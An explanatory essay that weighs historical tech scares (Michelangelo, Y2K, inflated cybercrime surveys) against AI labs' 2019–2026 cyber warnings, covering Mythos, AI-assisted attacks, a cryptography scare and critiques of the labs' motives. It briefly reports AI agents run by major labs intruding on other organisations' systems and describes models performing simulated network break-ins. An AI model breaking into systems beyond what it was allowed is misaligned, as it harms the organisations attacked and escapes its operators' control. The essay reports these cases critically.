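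Better estimates were available at the time. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at the National Computer Security Association, told Smith he had advised reporters early on to expect no more than 10,000 infected machines worldwide. The association was also a business, but it had some reason not to contradict McAfee, who had paid it that February to test his software against five competitors he had chosen.

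The exaggeration did harm beyond prompting unnecessary purchases. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*, a history supplied by Solomon's company, argues that the backlash discredited people who recommended sensible precautions, and that this outweighed any benefit from greater awareness. A few computers lost data to Michelangelo on 6 March in later years, perhaps partly because their owners had dismissed the threat as hype.

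### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive storage space by writing 1965 as 65. A program calculating the age of someone born that year would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. A credit card that expired in "00" would seem to have expired in 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives an early example from 1992, when 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

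Programmers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year, or add a rule such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Either fix was easy in one place, but a large company had to find every place where its systems used a date. Many software suppliers had written the faulty programs and now sold the replacements. Thomas, who led international work on the problem at the consulting firm Deloitte, was irritated that programmers who had caused some of the faults earned very high salaries for repairing them.

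Nobody knows what the Y2K work cost. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says there is little evidence for it. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion and attributes the worldwide figure of $500 billion to a *Newsweek* journalist.

Most of the failures in 2000 were minor. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A few were serious. The Pentagon couldn't process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. In Britain, a program at nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

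The economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the danger from the Y2K bug was overstated, and he made the fullest case for this in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He argues there that most organisations should have repaired only critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. Italy's official body for the problem didn't meet until February 1999, and much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet these countries had hardly more trouble than Britain or the United States. Many of America's 23 million small businesses weren't ready either, and few of them reported problems.

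Defenders of the spending reply that Italy had more protection than it seemed. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 spending per telephone line from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the World Bank funded. Telephone lines are a crude substitute for the number of computers. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38, so Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States.

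Countries that spent little also benefited from work done elsewhere. Once a supplier fixed a program, customers anywhere could install the new version. In 1996 repairs cost a dollar or two per line of code, but automatic tools later cut the cost to a few pennies, so late starters could do the same work for much less. Multinational companies also helped. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* reports that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year.

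Some failures abroad also went unreported. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the Senate committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems". They could have concealed a small failure, such as a wrong date on an invoice, but not a national power cut.

Quiggin gives two answers to the argument about shared repairs. First, he says the official account described vast numbers of lifts, machines and other devices that somebody had to check individually, and software from abroad couldn't have checked them. This seems right, and it counts heavily against the most alarming forecasts. Second, he argues that if waiting was cheap and safe, Australia should have waited too. Perhaps Australia could have, but not every country could, because somebody had to pay to develop the tools.

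Thomas, who had strong reason to defend the industry, concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell equipment and services. Some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to replace it. The wider problem was real, but the danger to those customers was fabricated.

Quiggin nevertheless gives sellers only a secondary role, saying that they amplified an existing concern. Managers risked little by spending too much, because they could credit the spending if nothing went wrong. If something went wrong after they had spent too little, they could expect blame and, in the United States, a lawsuit.

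How much of the money was wasted is still unclear. According to Barton in the *New Zealand Herald*, the market research company IDC estimated that the hype had cost $70 billion worldwide, about a fifth of the $320 billion IDC estimated was spent in total. The head of New Zealand's year 2000 commission objected that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. Quiggin thinks most of the spending was wasted, while the Senate committee, which had spent two years urging people to prepare, judged all of it necessary.

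### How one answer can add a billion

Good counts of the damage would help settle such arguments, but estimates of losses from computer crime are often unreliable. For many of them, researchers survey people about how much they lost and multiply the average by the population. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that the answers of one or two people can account for most of the result.

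Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to represent a population of 100 million, so each respondent represents 100,000 people. If 20 respondents truthfully report losing 500 each, the survey total is 10,000 and the national estimate is 10,000 × 100,000, or one billion. If one more respondent falsely reports a loss of 10,000, the estimate doubles to two billion. Mistakes in the other direction matter much less. A victim who forgets a loss of 500 lowers the estimate by only 50 million, and nobody can report a loss below zero.

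In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the FTC discarded two answers, one of them from a person who claimed to have lost $999,999 through theft of intellectual property. Including both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling them. The FTC doesn't sell protection against identity theft, so a survey can produce a wildly inflated figure even when no dishonest seller is involved.

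The problem gets worse when few people are victims. If 1% of the population has suffered a crime and another 1% invents one, half of the reported victims aren't real, and surveying more people won't fix this. Victims may also be more willing to respond than other people. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will overestimate their share of the population by a factor of about five.

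Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any estimate that doesn't disclose how concentrated the losses are, for example by giving the median (the loss of the middle victim) as well as the average. A 2007 survey by the research company Gartner found an average loss of $857 from phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, but a median of only $200. A few large answers had evidently pulled up the average. Discarding all large answers would also be wrong, because some people really do lose very large sums, and a survey of 1,000 people may miss them.

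This uncertainty is convenient for sellers of security. Florêncio and Herley found claims, made over about two years, that put cybercrime at anywhere from $560 million to $1 trillion. A company that wants to frighten customers can quote the highest published figure rather than invent one.

### Judging a warning after a quiet day

Even a perfect count of the damage on 1 January 2000 wouldn't show whether the preparations had been worthwhile, because a quiet day was likely both if the fault had never been serious and if engineers had repaired a serious fault. Herley described the difficulty that no quiet year can refute an open-ended warning. Setting a date avoids that difficulty, but it doesn't help much if nearly everyone takes precautions.

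People who took no precautions but were otherwise similar can provide more evidence. Italy is a poor example because it did prepare and also benefited from other countries' repairs. The Senate committee's list of failures includes better examples. Some American shops that hadn't installed a free upgrade to their payment software, CyberCash, charged customers more than once for the same purchase. A small trucking firm in Portland that hadn't upgraded its accounting program couldn't open its accounts. These cases suggest that the upgrades prevented failures. They also support Quiggin, since the failures were a nuisance that a business could deal with afterwards.

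A forecast is also more useful if it distinguishes between people who prepare and people who don't. In early 1999 the Senate committee predicted "a bump in the road" for the United States and the most serious trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The calm in the United States could mean either that preparation worked or that the fault was less dangerous than feared. But other countries were calm too, contrary to the committee's prediction, and the committee admitted that this was "somewhat surprising". Either the fault was less dangerous than the committee thought or other countries had prepared better than it knew.

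Sometimes a fault can be tested directly before the date when it is expected. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting people in or out. The following year a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Such tests proved that the danger was real in particular places and also showed where it was exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999, after most of the money had been spent, pointed to a rate of 0.001%.

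It was known what Michelangelo would do, but not how many machines had it. Scanning 1,000 PCs chosen at random in February 1992 would have largely answered that question. If 15% of all PCs had the virus, the scan should have found about 150. The National Computer Security Association thought that without precautions the virus could damage at most one American PC in 2,500, in which case the scan would probably have found none. Cluley notes that checking a computer for Michelangelo took a second or two. Symantec's free program took far longer because it also searched files that couldn't contain the virus, and Cluley suspects that customers wouldn't have trusted a quicker check.

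## AI companies' cyber warnings compared with what happened

AI companies have warned about their own models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version. GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text well enough to write several convincing paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and phishing emails. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth the size, called the decision an experiment, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

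OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said at the final release that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

After Y2K, people could credit the calm to the precautions. GPT-2 is easier to judge because from November 2019 anyone could run the full model, with no precautions left in place, and no wave of fake news followed. Some misuse surely went unnoticed, since nobody can count machine-written spam, but the danger from this model was evidently small. OpenAI's view of the danger also changed. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing its next model, GPT-3. Their purposes ranged much more widely than the disinformation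 OpenAI had worried about, and included spam for dubious medical products.

OpenAI got a lot of publicity from GPT-2, but it had no product to sell at the time and had openly stated its doubts. It overestimated the danger, but that alone doesn't show that it exaggerated on purpose.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic also warned that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks with little human help, and that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities.

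Anthropic didn't put Mythos on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen named partners, including Amazon Web Services and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese technology site, gives the price as $125 per million output tokens (fragments of words) and notes that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It criticises Anthropic for warning that there was no way back and then listing the price of access on the same page.

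At that price, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens of output. In Altman's joke, $100 million was the price of the bomb shelter, but in Project Glasswing it was the value of the credits Anthropic offered for free. Offering free credits can still be a way to sell, as Microsoft's free year of security tools was.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic hadn't given a rate of false positives (alarms raised where there is no real problem) or compared Mythos with the tools that security engineers already use. Both omissions matter. If a tool reports 1,000 flaws and 900 are false, sorting out the real ones may take more work than finding them some other way. And if an existing tool would have found 90 of the 100 real flaws, the new one adds only ten.

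Anthropic published a partial check. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic paid the contractors, and agreement on severity in selected reports doesn't show how often the whole search produced false positives.

Software maintainers are better placed to judge, because they have to decide whether each reported flaw is real. Two had very different experiences. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a previous search. Mozilla's engineers later reported almost no false positives, largely because their system had to produce a test that triggered the fault before a person looked at it.

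Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, was less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he wrote that Mythos had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already analyzed curl's code and prompted a few hundred fixes, and Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than they were. He thought AI tools in general were far better than older tools that don't use AI, though.

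Five reports are too few to calculate a rate, and curl is one of the most heavily inspected programs. Still, the two cases suggest that Khlaaf asked the right questions. The answers depend on whether a machine can check each finding and how many other tools have searched the same code.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had Mythos attempt a simulated break-in to a company network. The break-in had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed them all. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended network.

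Outsiders therefore confirmed that Mythos was an advance on earlier models and that many of its findings were real, but nobody outside Anthropic confirmed the "thousands". How dangerous a general release would have been is also highly debatable, because a simulated network differs from a guarded one.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. The discovery supports Anthropic's claim that AI can find serious flaws in widely used software, and shows that this ability is not limited to Anthropic's models.

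TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. In November, researchers using AI found a critical flaw in Java, another very common language. Tangermann's *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (2026) reports that companies rushed to install the patches and caused widespread outages. The Java patches did visible damage before any attack did, as a repair had at the Pentagon on 1 January 2000.

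On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

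Japan's figures are more striking. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. The PHP flaws probably don't explain the rise, because the fixes came out five days after the count ended. But one weakness in a widely used service can produce hundreds of reports. People in Japan think AI played a part in many of the breaches, but this is weaker evidence than tracing AI's role would be.

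On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Tangermann also mentions an attack by an "AI swarm" that partly shut down Ghana's financial system.

Government agencies don't sell AI models, so their reports are better evidence than a lab's. The reports support the claim that AI has made attacks more common, but they don't show that Mythos caused any of the increase or that a general release of Mythos would have caused more. The attackers in the NCSC's account used two kinds of model. For Anthropic, attacks with cheap open models are an outside danger, while any attacks that used resold access to Claude are an own-product danger. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used each kind.

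At least one case of the second kind is well described. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic could see the activity on its own servers. Outsiders can't easily count such attacks, and nobody else can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

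The attacks also differed from those Anthropic had stressed. Its April announcement was mostly about unknown flaws that a very capable model could find and exploit. According to the NCSC, the autumn's attackers mostly used familiar methods more cheaply, and a company that installed its updates and used strong logins was well protected. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-3, when the people misusing it turned out to be interested in spam. The difference matters to buyers because ordinary precautions cost much less than access to a frontier model.

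### The encryption scare

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA. Websites mainly use RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography to prove their identity and protect traffic. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number, which is 2,048 binary digits long in RSA-2048. A big enough quantum computer could find them. Nobody has built one, but spies can store encrypted data now and read it once someone does, so NIST, the American standards body, has published "post-quantum" replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

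| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 November | Anthropic privately shares draft papers about lattices with outside cryptographers and the US government |
| 28 November | *The Guardian* reports that AI labs are holding significant findings about cryptography |
| 28–29 November | Elon Musk repeats a claim that an AI lab can break RSA-2048 |
| 30 November | Anthropic's shares rise by more than 15%; that evening it publishes the lattice papers, and a panel of cryptographers publishes its verdict |
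| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed other discoveries, which affect cryptography in use |
| 3 December | Anthropic's shares reach a record high |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the undisclosed discoveries |

*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that claims that AI had broken RSA had circulated on social media before Musk joined in. But Musk gave them a far larger audience. Tangermann reports that Musk posted that he had heard from a "few people" that a lab had an algorithm for breaking RSA-2048. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, so a rival spread the claim that did most to make Anthropic look powerful. Germany's cybersecurity agency began to review the claim. BriefTea's *Musk fuels claim AI lab cracked RSA-2048 encryption* noted on 30 November that nobody had published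 evidence and no lab had claimed a break.

People who knew something also kept the speculation going. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it didn't concern RSA. Charles Hoskinson, another of those Anthropic had briefed, published a coded fingerprint of a paper's title, which would later prove that he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how somebody then used AI models to guess titles until one matched the fingerprint. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), on the German site Finanzen.net, reports that a cryptic post by one of Anthropic's security engineers stirred up the rumours.

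Anthropic said nothing about the RSA rumour. Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had confirmed any advance. If Anthropic had held only the lattice papers, it could have ended the rumour with one sentence. But it almost certainly also held confidential findings about cryptography in use, so a broad denial would have been misleading and a narrow one would have shown attackers where not to look. This may be why it stayed silent, though Anthropic hasn't given a reason.

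Investors reacted before they knew what the research was. Anthropic first sold shares to the public earlier in November at $83, and the price then fell into the $70s before reaching $107 on 30 November, up 36% in five days. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) treats the rumours as the most prominent of several causes. The price held up the next morning, even after the papers turned out to be about something else (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*). On 3 December it touched $123.18 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). By then the American government had said publicly that AI companies had found something real, so the two jumps may have had different causes.

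#### What the lattice papers found

One of the four papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography, particularly a slower variety that uses less regular lattices. An unreleased version of Claude produced the results, and Anthropic published computer-checked proofs.

The number of steps in the attack grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the size of each block in the lattice and c depends on the number of blocks. The standards use n = 256, which has a base-2 logarithm of 8, so the attack takes about 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. If c were 1, doubling n to 512 would raise the number of steps only from 2^64 to 2^81. An attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. This slow growth interested theorists because it means that making the blocks larger adds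 much less security than they had believed.

In practice c is far above 1. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had formed to assess such discoveries, and several members had seen the results two weeks in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. That implies a c of more than about 15 in the simplified formula. The older attacks need far fewer operations, but they are also well beyond anyone's reach. The improvement also doesn't apply directly to the standards, because they get their extra strength from more blocks, not larger ones.

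Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, took a graver view of the result. He wrote that the lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and that some of the main replacements for today's cryptography were therefore not really post-quantum. But he accepted that the attack was impractical, and CIRG accepted that somebody would probably improve it. They disagreed more about what it means for a problem to be hard than about the mathematics. An engineer choosing a standard this year needs CIRG's answer, and CIRG advised continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each system can support.

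Anthropic's own description was close to the panel's. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company calling the two standards among "the strongest public key algorithms available", though the company had become somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Anthropic's description doesn't read like an attempt to frighten customers. The exaggeration about RSA came from social media and Musk.

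#### The discoveries nobody will describe

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's cyber office and CISA announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA and its partners judged that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which breaks codes and advises on making them, separately told the operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

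Some early reports, including Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected this warning with the lattice papers, but there were already reasons to doubt the connection. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA had referred to companies in the plural and had not changed its recommendation of the lattice standards. The NSA would be unlikely to urge everyone to adopt those standards faster if it were worried about them.

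In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online while they were testing unreleased models. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice papers and leave the post-quantum standards intact. The companies had reported them to the government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

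Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have been working from hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, studied which methods the NSA told operators to remove. He inferred that the most common elliptic curves, those with 256-bit keys, were probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that an ordinary computer could carry out the attack (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can include attacks that are still impractical. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

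Others thought people were reading too much into the government's encryption warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the move to new standards a strategic priority, not an emergency.

Martin called the rumour about RSA false on 1 December, and no public evidence for it has appeared since. The NSA's guidance suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, which would be odd advice if AI had defeated RSA in general. But the guidance doesn't endorse 2,048-bit keys, and the companies haven't ruled out that RSA is affected. The specific claim that Musk repeated remains unsupported. *The Guardian*'s vaguer report that the labs had significant findings they weren't publishing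 was right, so it was premature to dismiss the whole scare as hype on 1 December.

On 30 November, Anthropic said that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true of the published papers, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover everything Anthropic knew about cryptography, and in that sense it was too reassuring. Anthropic understated a danger, or at least left part of it out, apparently in consultation with the government, even though companies that sell protection have an obvious motive to overstate dangers.

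Outsiders can't easily judge the size of the danger. Independent cryptographers could calculate how much computation the attack in the lattice papers required and publish the result the same evening, but the people who know the details of the secret findings can't speak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands them to be sworn to secrecy and at risk of losing access to further information if they go public. Secrecy gives defenders time, but the public then has to trust the companies and the NSA, an agency that many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, though there is no public evidence either way.

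The companies' changes to their own systems are more informative than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Migrating early costs money and takes engineers' time, which issuing a warning does not, so the plan suggests that the people who know the details think the danger is real. Anyone can easily check the plan by connecting to a company's servers and seeing which cryptography they offer.

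Acting on the warning too quickly is also risky. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of Y2K without the years of planning and testing, and the outages after the Java patches make that fear reasonable. Some businesses will gain from the rush. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing cryptography, told Otto that the NSA's alert was "yet another wake-up call". But NIST and CIRG, which don't sell such tools, also recommended migrating, and did so before anyone knew about the secret findings, so a buyer who distrusts Keyfactor still has good reason to migrate.

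### How much one company can control

The cryptographic weaknesses are hard to assign to one form of danger. They are features of the mathematics, so no AI company created them, and for a bank they are an outside danger. But nobody can use a weakness until somebody finds it, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI found these. The companies argue in their defence that others would have found them anyway. "American labs are not the only research labs," Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, and two labs had made such discoveries separately.

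The history of GPT-2 supports this argument, since outsiders copied the model within six months. What happened after Mythos also supports it. Later in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two out of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos. Restricting a model to chosen partners isn't easy either. Within weeks of the Glasswing announcement, an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Mythos.

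When one lab holds back a dangerous model, it therefore delays the danger until a rival has an equivalent. Defenders can use that time to make repairs, and they could have six months or only three weeks, depending on how far behind the rival is.

That calculation assumes the first lab doesn't affect its rival's schedule, which favors the lab. If the rival would have needed twelve months on its own, but needs six because the first lab showed it was possible and provided a model to learn from, the lab has brought the danger forward by six months. There is some evidence that this happens. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic has an interest in describing its competitors as copyists. But if the accusation is true, part of the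 danger from their models came from Anthropic's own product, which weakens the excuse that somebody else would have done it.

Restraint can achieve the least with open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release. Their makers can still decide what to train them on. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

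Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That reduction doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Most of the new hacking ability survived, probably because it comes from being good at programming in general. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to train the missing material back in. The figures are Moonshot's own, and a developer that wants to look responsible benefits from publishing them.

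Even so, Moonshot reduced the danger in the model itself and charged nobody for the protection. The model remained competitive, leading the open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index in early December. A developer that says it can do nothing about misuse except sell a safeguard would have to explain why it couldn't do the same. One good reason might be that a model that knows less about attacks may also be worse at finding flaws for defenders. Anthropic instead kept the ability in Mythos and restricted who could use it. That protects Glasswing's partners better than a weakened model would, but only the organisations on the list can use Mythos to search their own code.

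## Evidence on the motives behind AI companies' warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what their developers intend, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, also backed the warning. Many commentators still concluded that it was a marketing stunt.

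People who distrust a company's warning may doubt that the speaker believes it, object that the speaker gains from it, or think it is false. These are separate questions. A man who sells flood barriers and warns that the river will flood this spring may believe it and be wrong, or he may be lying and turn out to be right, and he earns the same commission in both cases. If he were proved to have lied, his warning would no longer count as evidence, but his neighbours would still need to check whether the river is likely to flood.

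### Three charges

Some critics charge that the warnings advertise the power of the product. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that AI companies have spent enormous sums before showing that they can earn them back, so they need investors to believe that the technology is the most powerful ever made, which an extinction warning implies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour adds that insiders treat the danger as a reason to keep building, because they say somebody less careful will otherwise build it first.

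Serazio and Seymour argue that the warnings benefit AI companies, but neither accuses the speakers of lying. Serazio says the warnings help sales "intentional or not", and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. A weakness in their argument is that a lab can show off a model's power without mentioning extinction, for instance by publishing a difficult mathematical proof. Anthropic's share price did jump during the encryption scare, but investors were reacting to a rumour about what a model could do. The prospect of being killed by a company's product would give them no reason to own its shares.

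Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors responded to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote that companies' decisions were already causing harm, including exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, large amounts of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in a 2024 essay that calling machines "superhuman" because they do tasks well teaches people to value themselves only for their output. A company would much rather discuss a hypothetical machine in 2030 than its present use of copyrighted books, for which it can be sued.

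Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish article on that summer's AI hype, argues that phrases such as "out-of-control models" shift responsibility from companies to their products. Companies had occasion to use such phrases in 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, mentions several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. "Rogue AI breaks into company" and "company fails to supervise its software" can describe the same event, but only the second makes clear that the company running the software may be liable.

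Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present ones, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the claim that such warnings distract ordinary readers. The experiments didn't test how legislators, who have limited time, divide their attention.

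The most common charge, made on both the left and the right, is that companies use fear to win rules that burden their rivals, as the bootleggers did with the Baptists' help. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in the people building AI deciding how they are governed than in rogue machines. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and warns that heavier regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. The best version of the charge comes from Karpf (2026), who thinks Amodei is sincere. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* argues that Amodei wants the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would add little to Anthropic's expenses but would cost its rivals a good deal.

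### Tufekci on who profits from panics

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci combined parts of these charges in "The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time", a *New York Times* essay of 5 December 2026 (summarised in Parekh 2026, *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic*). She describes a cycle in which an alarming story spreads, the leading labs call for rules, and the story turns out to be less serious than people feared. Her examples are a badly monitored experiment with AI agents in July, the outages in November (which she attributes to old and brittle software), and the encryption scare, during which Anthropic stayed silent while its shares rose. She says she can't prove that the companies engineer these panics, "but they sure do profit from them".

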